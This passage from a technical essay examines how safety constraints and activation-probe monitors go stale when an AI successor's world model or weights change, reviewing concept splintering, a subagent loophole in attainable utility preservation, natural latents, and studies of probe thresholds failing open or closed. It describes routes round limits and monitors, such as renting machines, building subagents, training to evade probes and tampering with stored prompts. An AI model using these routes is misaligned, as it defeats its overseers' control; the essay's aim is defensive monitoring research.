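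Two new labels would be enough to choose between the rules, but more reference cases from before the discovery would not help. A decision about one rented machine would eliminate two of the rules, and a decision about one idle machine would then leave only one. Both decisions depend on the limit's purpose. A cap on computing power should probably count idle machines as well as rented ones, for a total of 40, since the successor could start using the idle ones at any moment. The count for a limit on altering software is 10.

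The number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of features that used to coincide. Suppose the successor had also paid for every machine it controlled and for no others. Three yes-or-no features have eight combinations, and the old cases label only two of them. The other six could each be labeled either way, so 2⁶ = 64 rules would fit. Most would be too contrived to count as natural, but the developers would still have more than four to consider.

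Developers can't simply list in advance which features that match in training might later differ, as Armstrong's experiments with images show. In the simplest experiment, each training image has one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros labelled "zero" or two ones labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper-left curve of the top zero would also be enough to sort the images, as would hundreds of other fragments. If the system later receives many images with a zero above a one, the distinction between top and bottom matters. If it receives digits whose left and right halves don't match, a different distinction matters. Armstrong concludes in AXRP's interview that the later, unlabelled data determine which features stop matching. Those data still don't determine which of the features the label referred to.

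The successor's own behaviour can also cause features that used to go together to diverge. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, an AI that enforces the law is trained while the law is fixed or changes for reasons outside its control. Once the AI has enough influence, the law depends on what it does. Something similar could happen with the machine limit. If the successor does better by finishing more jobs, and only credentials count towards the limit, it has a reason to rent machines. The 30 machines in the table might then become 300, even if the successor doesn't intend to get around the limit.

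Further learning can sometimes reunite concepts that earlier learning separated. The essay's example is an AI that has to make people happy and enforce the law, and has never seen a case in which these conflict. When they do, its training doesn't determine which comes first. It might then learn that its programmers approved of both, and use the more general idea of approval to decide. A successor could likewise form a concept such as "computing capacity at my disposal", which covers both its own machines and the rented ones. The developers could use that concept in a new translation, but only if they wanted to limit capacity.

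### A safety restriction that stops limiting power

Armstrong also applies the idea to a restriction that researchers designed for safety. *Attainable utility preservation*, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, discourages an AI system from gaining or losing power while it pursues its main goal. It does this by penalising changes in how well the system could achieve a range of other goals. Let Vᵢ(s, a) be how much of goal i the system could attain after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is proportional to

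Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s, ∅)|

If a system took over a data centre, it could do much better at almost any goal that needs computing, so the penalty would be large. If it tidied a desk, the penalty would be close to zero. In ordinary situations like these, the formula tracks power fairly well.

Armstrong argues that the penalty stops tracking power in more general situations, and an earlier objection of his concerns subagents. Suppose a system could attain 5 units of some other goal if it did nothing. It builds a second system that pursues the first one's main goal with far greater resources and ensures that the first could still attain exactly 5 units of the other goal. The penalty for that goal is |5 − 5| = 0, although the two systems together have become very powerful. The formula is still well defined, but it measures what the first system could attain by itself, which no longer corresponds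 to the power it has created. The credentials rule failed in much the same way when other people's machines could do the successor's work.

One possible defence is to write constraints only in terms that learning can't revise, such as raw sensor readings and the commands a system sends. "Send jobs to at most 10 network addresses" would mean the same thing before and after any change of ontology. However, a supplier can receive a job at one address and spread it over 30 machines, so a constraint can keep its meaning and still fail to serve its purpose.

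### Concepts that a later model must contain

A *latent variable* is something a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that the things people value are usually latent variables in their world models, not the detailed physical state of the universe. Many things they want to restrict, including control over a machine, are also latent variables.

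Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is *natural* over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy.* Either part is enough to work out Λ by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

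The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example of an approximate natural latent. You can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one portion gives you almost no information about a distant portion. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* gives a more everyday example, in which two people watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners. The room's contents are the intended natural latent, because each person can identify them from one feed and they explain why the feeds agree.

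Let Λ be the parent's concept and Λ′ the successor's. The basic theorem is that if Λ satisfies redundancy and Λ′ satisfies mediation, then Λ is a function of Λ′. This is because X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, and Λ′ accounts for all the information they share. Anyone who knows Λ′ can therefore work out Λ, even if the successor has no name for it.

Wentworth and Lorell then ask when the parent can be sure in advance that a translation will exist, without knowing which latent the successor will use. If both latents satisfy mediation, the translation is guaranteed exactly when the parent's latent Λ is natural, meaning that it also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy is necessary because the successor could use X₁ itself as its latent. X₁ satisfies mediation trivially, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. The translation then exists only if X₁ determines Λ. The successor could equally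 use X₂, so X₂ must determine Λ as well.

### How much error the theorem allows

Exact natural latents are very rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects the two conditions with two older measures from information theory, which are the most information that both parts determine exactly and the least information that accounts for everything they share. An exact natural latent requires the two measures to be equal, and for most probability distributions they aren't. For example, if two cameras record whether a light is on and each is wrong 1% of the time, there is nothing informative that you can work out with certainty from either recording alone.

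The theorem therefore has to tolerate error, and it does. Let ε_med be the error in the mediation condition and ε_red the error in the redundancy condition, both in bits. Then

H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where H(Λ | Λ′) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains once you know Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. They nearly always have the same majority unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. The calculated ε_red is 0.058 bits, so the theorem implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

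A translation tolerates much less deviation from the assumption that both agents make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a communication channel with a million bits of input and a million bits of output. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, so its natural latent is the whole message. The other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, so its natural latent is empty. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, but their latents differ by a million bits.

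This is a serious limitation for a successor that keeps learning, because useful discoveries usually change its predictions. In the online discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, one respondent concedes the gap and expects it to arise when updating on new information. The post on tiny mixtures offers a partial repair by showing that a natural latent constructed in one particular way changes only by a bounded amount, though the bound loosens as the number of variables grows.

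Some readers of that post doubted that the result was a flaw. A single experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, so perhaps a small amount of evidence should sometimes replace one set of concepts with another. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it also means that a small amount of evidence can remove the guarantee for someone who relies on a translated constraint.

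### Testing "controls a machine"

We can test the concept of control with two sets of records. Let X₁ be the access logs, which show whose credentials open each machine, and X₂ the job records, which show whose work each machine runs. Redundancy held at handoff because either set alone was enough to tell which machines the successor controlled.

Mediation is more doubtful. Even if you know that the successor controls a machine, the records are still correlated, since a login at 3 a.m. makes it more likely that a job started just after 3 a.m. Control is therefore not a full natural latent over these records. This doesn't matter for the basic theorem, because only the successor's latent has to satisfy mediation. As long as the successor's model fully accounted for the correlation between logins and jobs, it contained enough information to recover control.

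Redundancy fails after the discovery of suppliers. The access logs now show that the successor holds the credentials for 10 machines, while the job records show that it directs the work on 38. Suppose there are 1,000 machines in all, and the successor does neither for 960 of them. If you pick a machine at random, your uncertainty about whether the successor directs its work is about 0.23 bits. Checking whether the successor holds the credentials reduces this only to about 0.20 bits, so the access logs are now almost useless for telling which machines it directs.

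A figure of 0.20 bits may still sound small beside the 0.12 bits in the coin example, and it is small because most machines have nothing to do with the successor. If 38 of a million machines ran the successor's work, the uncertainty about which ones did would be about 0.0006 bits per machine, and a rule that missed all 38 would look almost perfect by this measure. An average error in bits is therefore a poor guide for a constraint on rare events, and developers would need to check the error separately for the cases that matter.

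Other concepts look more promising. Besides temperature, Wentworth and Lorell's examples include quantities that stay the same while everything around them gets scrambled. A building's electricity use has some of these properties, since you can estimate it from the supply meter or from the heat the cooling system removes. A successor's spending leaves matching entries in the company's bank records and the suppliers' invoices. A limit on spending would have caught the 30 rented machines, unless the successor had obtained them without spending money, for example by doing work for the supplier.

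However, spending is only a stand-in for computing power. If the price of computing falls by half, the same budget buys twice as much. "Money spent" can keep its meaning from one model to the next while the spending limit becomes less effective at serving its purpose. Concepts such as harm, consent and deception seem even harder to translate, because there are few pairs of records in which either record alone would reveal them. One reader of the natural latents paper similarly argues that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine even approximately.

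### A translation can exist while the old rule fails

A concept that fails the conditions may still be translatable. The conditions are necessary only for a guarantee that covers every latent the successor might use, and a particular successor may happen to have what is needed. The successor in the machine example can express all four rules in its own terms but has no reason to prefer one of them, which is the problem Armstrong's definition identifies. Armstrong doesn't say when a concept will survive, and told AXRP that the formalism is general enough to produce toy examples of both success and failure. In Armstrong's view, how well human values extend to new situations is more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

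Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that some function from Λ′ to Λ exists, and the rule in use may be a different function. Suppose a successor represents a coin by its probability p of landing heads, and its developers write the rule "p is greater than 0.5" for coins that favour heads. After retraining, the successor represents the same coin by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). This carries the same information, but the correct rule is now "greater than 0". If the developers keep the old threshold of 0.5, the rule misclassifies every coin with a chance of heads between 50% and about 62%. For example, a coin with a 60% chance of heads has log-odds of about 0.41, so the rule classifies it as not favouring heads. The theorem implies that a correct new rule exists, but it doesn't show that the old one has stopped working.

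## Measuring and detecting staleness in updated models

The coin rule with its outdated threshold has a close counterpart in deployed language models. Developers increasingly attach probes to these models to flag harmful requests or personal data. To make a probe, they collect prompts that people have labelled, for example as harmful or harmless, record the model's activations on each one, and find the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups. The probe ties a human-labelled concept to the internal representation of one version of the model, much as the credentials rule tied "control" to the concepts the successor had at handoff. Developers who update the model but keep the old probe are relying on a translation made for the earlier version. They can measure how accurate the probe still is by using it to score labelled prompts on the updated model.

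Probes are the closest thing to a translated constraint that researchers have tested in large numbers, but the match isn't exact. A probe restricts a system only once somebody decides what happens when it fires. In most of these experiments, the "successor" is also an updated copy of the same model, with the same layers in the same order, so the failure rates are probably lower than they would be for a handoff between systems of different design.

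The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### How often old probes fail

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe, or monitor, on two small open models, Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), then updated the models and left the probes unchanged. One monitor detected harmful requests and another detected personal information. A third, the refusal monitor, distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones that merely sound unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The fourth detected high-stakes situations, using prompts that Duan generated from templates.

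Five of the 12 updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. The other seven used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning (further training on new examples) that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Duan trained three such sets, one for following general instructions, one for refusing unsafe requests and one for removing personal information from text. Three more updates merged the same three sets permanently into the model. The last, called QLoRA, applied the refusal training to a model that Duan had already quantized.

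Duan read each model at six depths and trained five probes at each depth, on different subsets of the examples. With two models, four monitors and 12 updates, this would have given 2,880 test cells, but three of the quantized versions were not publicly available for Gemma, which left 2,520. Duan counted a drop as large if the probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and a probe as unusable if its AUROC ended below 0.70.

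| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The split makes sense because quantization is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. Merging the extra weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the training rather than from how the developer serves the model. QLoRA looks worst, but part of the gap may come from the training data, because its figure covers only the refusal training, while the LoRA figures average three kinds.

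The rate of large drops also varied widely by monitor, from 7.9% of cells for refusal to 21.0% for high stakes, 35.9% for harmfulness and 57.1% for privacy. These rates include quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. For fine-tuned models alone, the privacy probe must therefore have had a large drop in 82% to 86% of cells, and it became unusable in 43%. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow, surface-level property that training can easily displace. The privacy probe also started with a lower AUROC than the others, about 0.85, and two of the seven fine-tuning updates specifically changed how the model handles personal information. However, the refusal monitor held up fairly well after refusal training, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always ruin its monitor.

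That ranking of monitors may not carry over to other training recipes. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used the same safe and unsafe prompts, the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same six depths, but fine-tuned the model on only 256 or 512 refusal examples. Ordinary probes, the most durable monitor in one study, lost about 0.05 to 0.08 of AUROC in the other, which is close to a large drop or past it.

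The number of cells can also make the results look more precise than they are. Each combination of model, monitor and update contributes 30 closely related probes, so the 2,520 cells come from only 84 separate combinations on two models. The finding that fine-tuning does far more damage than quantization is secure, because it holds for both models, but a developer should not expect to see exactly 43% or 54% on another model.

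### Whether the model still makes the old distinction

A probe can fail because the model has lost the distinction or because it now represents the distinction differently. To tell these apart, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. In most of these cases, the model still separated the old examples about as well as before, and the original probes had failed because of encoding drift.

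Duan also repaired old probes without labels, using a method called realignment. It fits a map from the updated model's activations back to the original's, the same kind of map used to transfer a probe from one language model to another.

Duan tested this in 216 cells. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. This standard was lenient, but the results were much better than it required. For privacy, the repaired probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, against 0.855 before the updates, and for harmfulness they slightly exceeded the original score. Fitting the maps to wrongly paired prompts, or replacing them with random rotations, made the probes much worse, so the improvement depended on matching the two representations.

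Reinforcement learning may do more lasting damage. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-parameter model as it learned to write code by trial and error. Their probe, which was unrelated to safety, read which task belonged to which item in a list the model had just seen. A probe trained on the starting model and never refitted fell from 86.4% accuracy to 71.4%, while probes refitted at each stage fell to 79.2%. Refitting recovered only about half of the loss, compared with nearly all of it in Duan's experiment. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't say how much of the remaining loss is information the model no longer has. But developers who update a successor by reinforcement learning, as Cursor does with its coding model, shouldn't assume that refitting will fully restore an old rule.

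Some probes last much longer. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, built probes to predict whether a partly trained model would solve a given problem. One design was a small neural network that read activations from every layer of the model. One such probe, from step 200,000 of training, had an AUROC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 on the final version, more than a million steps later. On a second model, Apertus-8B, an early probe fell from 0.781 to 0.743. Another design, which added LoRA weights to the model itself, fell from 0.674 to 0.568.

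These results are encouraging, but they concern task success, and a hard problem tends to stay hard throughout training. A probe that had mostly learned to recognise difficult questions would stay accurate for that reason alone. The scores also started lower, so they had less room to fall than those of a safety probe that starts at 0.95.

The form of the probe matters for safety monitors too. In Bakker and Louizos's method, the probe uses the angles between an input's activations and those of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, rather than the activations themselves. When they combined six layers in this way, fine-tuning lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.001 to 0.042, compared with 0.048 to 0.098 for ordinary probes. Using anchors at a single layer was less reliable, and on the larger model it did worse than an ordinary probe in every fine-tuning test.

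It isn't clear why the combined version lasts. If an update moved the anchors and the inputs together, developers should do better by running the anchors through the updated model and remeasuring the angles. Bakker and Louizos tried this, and it wasn't reliably better. In one setting the loss grew from 0.033 to 0.058. For now, the anchors' stored activations are among the things worth keeping from handoff.

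### A wrong threshold behind a good AUROC

AUROC measures how often harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. A working monitor also needs a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm, but AUROC doesn't depend on that threshold.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful prompts have the same spread around a mean of 2.33. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and half of the harmful ones, and the AUROC is 0.95. An update adds 1.3 to every score. Each harmful prompt still outranks the same harmless prompts, so the AUROC stays at 0.95. But the threshold now flags about 15% of harmless prompts and 90% of harmful ones.

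Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found almost exactly this in a real model. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both fixed while replacing the model with a later public version. When they replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. A service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would get about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

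Shire and Kim's main results cover 16 updates in 18 test cells, since they tested two of the updates on a second set of prompts. They say a cell fails closed when its false-alarm rate at least doubles, and fails open when the rate falls to half or less. In the first phase, most of the nine cells tested updates that turned a base model into an instruction-following one, and eight cells failed closed. In the second phase, most of the nine cells tested updates to models that already followed instructions; two cells failed closed and one failed open. The researchers also presented prompts to the model differently in the two phases, so these results don't show that the type of update caused the difference. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells, and all of them would pass Duan's criteria.

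The monitor failed open in only one case, but this is the more worrying kind of failure. When Mistral's instruction-following model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts the monitor flagged fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. False alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, so an operator who watched only the number of alarms might have thought the monitor had improved.

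Fine-tuning reduced the AUROC itself less in Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs, where the median change was about −0.009, than in Duan's, where it was −0.037. The reason is unclear because the two studies used different models, prompts and training data. One possible factor is that Duan counted probes at all six depths, whereas Shire and Kim used the depth at which the probe had worked best before the update. At other depths, they also saw falls of up to 0.106. A developer who uses one well-chosen layer may therefore see fewer large drops in AUROC than Duan's rates suggest, but still have a threshold that is badly off.

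### Checking the alarm rate without new labels

Developers can look for a misplaced threshold with the harmless prompts they used to set it. Shire and Kim propose an estimate that needs only the mean and standard deviation of those prompts' scores, μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Let T be the threshold and let N(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies above z. The estimated change in the false-alarm rate is

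G = N((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / N((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

and the check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For example, suppose T is 2.33, the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1. The estimated rate goes from 1% to about 4.8%, so the check fires.

A developer could instead count how many of the stored prompts now exceed the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, that count starts at about 10, so a few unusual prompts can change it a lot, while the estimate uses all 1,000 scores. But the two methods did about equally well in Shire and Kim's comparison, which covered 156 cells at many depths of the first-phase models. "Damaged" in the table means that the false-alarm rate on separate harmless prompts had doubled or halved.

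| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule, from Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 0% |
| Estimated alarm rate (G) | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct count of stored prompts | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 45.7% |

This comparison slightly favours the rate check over the AUROC rule, because it defines damage by the quantity that the rate check estimates. Duan's criteria instead assess whether the probe could still work at some threshold. The rate check uses only harmless prompts, so if an update lowered only the scores of harmful prompts, G would stay at 1 while detection collapsed. Developers need both kinds of check, and the AUROC rule requires labelled harmful prompts as well as harmless ones.

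### Why realignment can leave the threshold wrong

Realignment restored Duan's probes, but it did not reliably correct the threshold when Shire and Kim tested it in 27 units, nine from each phase and nine from their own fine-tuning runs. The realigned probes kept an acceptable AUROC in every unit, as the old probes had without repair. But when Shire and Kim fitted the map by ridge regression, a standard way of predicting one set of numbers from another, the false-alarm rate was wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 units. With a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations, it was wrong by that much in 13.

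A likely reason is that when a regression can't predict an old activation exactly, it predicts something closer to the average, which tends to squeeze the scores together. In the bell-curve example, suppose realignment removes the shift of 1.3 but leaves every score at 80% of its original value. The order of the prompts hasn't changed, so the AUROC is 0.95 again. But the monitor, which was too strict before realignment, is now too lax. Its threshold of 2.33 flags only about 0.2% of harmless prompts and 28% of harmful ones, compared with 50% of harmful ones originally.

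A rotation can't squeeze the scores in this way, which may be why it did better here. That can't be the full explanation, because when Shire and Kim fitted the maps on different prompts and compared them across all depths, the rotation gave the more accurate alarm rate in only two of seven pairs of models.

Setting a new threshold is simpler than explaining why the old one failed. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them. In all nine first-phase cells, this brought the average false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts to within 2% of its target. It didn't always restore detection. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% afterwards at the same false-alarm rate.

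The method also depends on the stored prompts. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work which found that a new threshold misses its target if the prompts come from a different population than the original ones. They also show that slight tampering with the stored prompts can disable the monitor, so neither the successor nor outsiders should be able to edit them.

### What fixed labels cannot measure

In all of these tests of safety monitors, every prompt kept the label it had before the update. This is a sensible way to measure encoding drift, because any change in the probe's accuracy must then come from the model. But keeping the labels fixed also means the tests can't detect splintering, in which the old labels remain correct but no longer determine what the concept covers.

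The privacy monitor's training examples count as personal if they contain specific details of the sort an official form asks for. Suppose a model later learns to identify people from combinations of ordinary facts, such as a job, a village and the make of a car. Containing a personal detail would no longer match letting the model work out who someone is, as it did before. A refitted probe could classify every old example correctly and still pass a description that the model can trace to one person. Somebody would have to decide whether the monitor was meant to catch such descriptions.

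Shire and Kim decided against using successive releases of Llama Guard, a family of models that classify unsafe text, as main test pairs, because its developers had changed the list of hazards as well as the model. That was the right choice for a study of thresholds, since the results would have mixed two kinds of change. But people who reconsider a concept of harm do revise the list of hazards, and there are no failure rates for that kind of change.

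Most of these updates also taught the models little about the world. Fine-tuning on a few hundred refusals can change how a model represents danger, but it is unlikely to teach the model, for example, that outside suppliers exist. Duan's 43% to 54% therefore estimates how often fine-tuning moves the encoding too far for an old probe to read. It does not measure how often a successor's discoveries split a concept, which could be much rarer or much more common.

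Testing for splintering would need a different design. Researchers could train a model on data in which two features always coincide, freeze a probe, and then teach the model facts that make the features separable. People who had written down the label's purpose beforehand would then label new cases in which the features differ. The increase in the probe's error from the old cases to the new ones would measure the damage from the split.

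### When to run a check

A developer can combine these findings into a routine, although only the parts that deal with encoding drift have much evidence. Duan recommends rechecking monitors by default after any fine-tuning and making quick spot checks after quantization. Small updates shouldn't be exempt. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25, 100 and 400 steps, the false-alarm rate was furthest off after 25 steps with all three sets of training data. The two sets that taught safe behaviour also pushed it more than five times as far off as general instructions did. Training meant to make a model safer may therefore be the kind most likely to disrupt its monitors.

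Changes to the setup around the weights should also prompt a check. The one update that failed open also changed two settings for handling long texts, and three other updates changed the standing instructions or formatting around each prompt. Shire and Kim couldn't separate the effects of these changes from those of the new weights, and a developer who sees the alarm rate jump won't be able to either.

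In these experiments, close resemblance between the old and new versions was a poor guide to whether the check could be skipped. On a common measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1, the activations of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 at every depth that Shire and Kim measured, yet the false-alarm rate more than tripled. Barez's proposal to limit how far a deployed model may move from the tested version relies on an idea similar to skipping the check when two versions are close.

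When there are too many monitors to check at once, Duan's statistical model can help a developer decide which to check first. It predicts the change in AUROC from facts available before anyone tests the updated version, including the kind of update, the monitor, the depth and the layout of the original activations. For kinds of update absent from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, against 0.58 for the best table of past averages. By checking the 30% of cells it ranked riskiest, a developer could find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than with simpler ways of choosing. For an AI model absent from the training data, it did little better than the table. Duan says it can rank monitors for checking but can't replace the check.

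Learning through memory needs its own trigger for a check, because it doesn't change the weights. Developers should load the successor's current memory before running the stored prompts, since a copy with an empty memory will get the same scores as at handoff, whatever the deployed copy has learned. They could also run a check whenever the successor gains a new tool or records a new way of getting something that a constraint limits. The note about suppliers would have met the second condition.

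### What to read and what counts as failure

No single number measures every kind of staleness. The last row of this table is an inference from Armstrong's account of splintering, and none of the studies above tested it.

| What to measure | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless cases flagged at the current threshold | Stored harmless cases | Falling scores for harmful cases |
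| Share of harmful cases flagged, by category | Labelled harmful cases in each category | Kinds of harm with no stored cases |
| AUROC | Labelled cases of both kinds | A threshold in the wrong place |
| How often rival rules disagree on current cases | Several rules that fit all the old cases | A distinction that none of the rules makes |

The second row is best reported separately for each category, because an overall average can hide a serious loss in one of them. Shire and Kim kept between 47 and 99 labelled harmful prompts for each of three categories. In tests with deliberately manipulated updates, these prompts revealed all eight cases where the stronger manipulation had cut detection in one category by at least 10 percentage points. They designed this check after seeing the results of the manipulation, so it may work less well against a manipulation they haven't seen.

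For the 10-machine limit, the last row would compare the credentials rule with the rule about directing work. The two rules gave the same result for every machine at handoff but later differed on 32, the 30 rented machines and the two idle ones. An alarm set to fire at the first difference would have caught the problem when the successor rented its first machine, but the developers would have needed the second rule before they knew why it mattered. They might get some rival rules by training several probes on the same reference cases and making each rely on different features, but they couldn't be sure that any probe would use the feature that was about to diverge from the others.

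The developers should decide what counts as failure before they see the results. They could start from cut-offs used in the studies, such as a doubling or halving of the alarm rate, a fall of 0.05 in AUROC, or an AUROC below 0.70. These are fairly arbitrary, and Shire and Kim fixed theirs after seeing their first scores. The number of failures also depends on the target false-alarm rate. Six of their 18 cells failed when thresholds were set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, and 11 failed at 1%. For a safety constraint, the error rates the developers agreed to tolerate at handoff are a better standard, because they reflect the harm a missed violation would do.

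Each updated model should be compared with the version at handoff, not with the previous release. If five successive updates each multiply the false-alarm rate by 1.4, every update can pass a check against the version before it, but the final rate is more than five times the rate at handoff.

### What to do until the problem is resolved

If a new version fails on the stored cases, the simplest response is to keep the old version in service. That is easy for a company that releases models one at a time, even if it releases them every few hours. It is harder when a deployed system learns through memory, where the equivalent is to restore an earlier copy of the memory and pause writing to it.

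The direction of the failure affects how urgent this is. A monitor that has failed closed still catches harmful requests, and its operators can put up with extra alarms for a while if they have enough reviewers. One that has failed open is letting violations through, so they should withdraw the new version or send many more cases to people at once. The repairs can then go from cheap to expensive. The developers can set a new threshold, then try realignment followed by another new threshold, and finally refit the probe on labelled cases. After each step they should repeat the measurements. (Training the model itself until the probe gives the right answers is a different and riskier remedy, because the model may learn to evade the probe.)

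None of these repairs will help with splintering, where the rules pass on every stored case but disagree about new ones. Armstrong proposes that a system become cautious when its old instructions have more than one natural reading in its new model, and more cautious the further those readings diverge. It should also ask people at that point. Human answers are slow and expensive, so the system should save its questions for cases where the existing labels no longer determine the answer.

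For the 10-machine limit, a cautious successor would obey the strictest of the four rules, which counts 40 machines. That count is over the limit, so the successor would rent no more machines and let its current rentals end. Meanwhile, it would ask the developers whether rented machines count and whether idle ones do.

A strict rule blocks more of the successor's work as concepts split further. If paying for a machine also no longer meant controlling it, the strictest rule would count every machine that the successor had credentials for, directed work on or paid for. With a few more splits like this, almost anything the successor did might break the limit on some reading, and it would have to stop work. The developers might then be tempted to switch the alarm off, so someone needs to respond promptly when a cautious default stops the work.

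Sometimes nobody will know what the limit was meant to cover. Armstrong distinguishes cases in which people have a clear view that the system hasn't learned from cases in which people are uncertain themselves. In the first kind, one question is enough. The second kind is more like the case of the parent that never had to consider rented machines, where no answer exists yet. Someone with the authority has to decide what the limit should mean from now on, and the strict reading has to stand until they do.

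## Translating once or renewing the translation

After handoff, the developers of the 10-machine system have three options. They can leave the credentials rule unchanged while the successor goes on learning, leave it unchanged but restrict the successor's learning so that the rule stays valid, or renew the translation whenever the successor revises its world model. There is a good argument for each policy, but each fails in some circumstances.

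### Fixing the rule and letting learning run

A fixed rule has the advantage that developers can spend weeks looking for loopholes in it, and nobody changes it afterwards. If they renew the rule four or five times a day, each version gets far less attention, and every renewal is a chance for a careless engineer, an outsider or the successor itself to loosen it.

One objection is that the credentials rule became outdated while still producing a plausible count. Constraints stated only in terms of sensor readings and commands to actuators, the parts through which a system acts on the world, would at least keep their meaning. De Blanc notes that designers can treat goals the same way. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel, and no discovery about physics changes what those numbers are.

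De Blanc finds relying on a reward signal unsatisfactory because the signal only stands in for the changes that people want in the world, and an agent may manipulate it instead. Limits on commands have a similar gap, as in the example of the supplier that spreads one job over 30 machines. Translation is also still needed at handoff if the successor has different tools from its parent. Limits on commands are still useful as a second line of defence.

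A more radical argument is that some agents never need a translation. Suppose designers write an agent's goals and starting beliefs in one fixed ontology, and the agent learns only by changing the probability it assigns to each hypothesis in that ontology. It can then never abandon the ontology. Surprising evidence will either make it more and more confused or, if the hypotheses are rich enough, lead it to explain the evidence in the old concepts. In both cases, its goals and constraints apply exactly as before.

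That argument is correct, but it only shows that the constraint stays well defined. The diamond maker that took nuclear physics for a simulation is an agent of this kind, and its goal no longer had much to do with diamonds as people know them. De Blanc adds that an agent with a fixed ontology is "not a very powerful agent". Developers are also not building successors like this, since neural networks form their concepts during training.

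### Certified limits on learning

Developers could prevent staleness, rather than discover it later, by restricting the successor's learning. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes the strictest version. Developers choose a property to preserve, such as an error rate of at most 10% on the original task, then look for a region around the model's current weights in which every setting of the weights provably has that property. They can train the model by any method, but if an update would take the weights outside the region, they move the weights back to the nearest point inside it.

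In symbols, let θ′ be a setting of the weights, P the distribution of the original cases, and φ the error on a case x with label y. A region T is safe to level δ if

E_P[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

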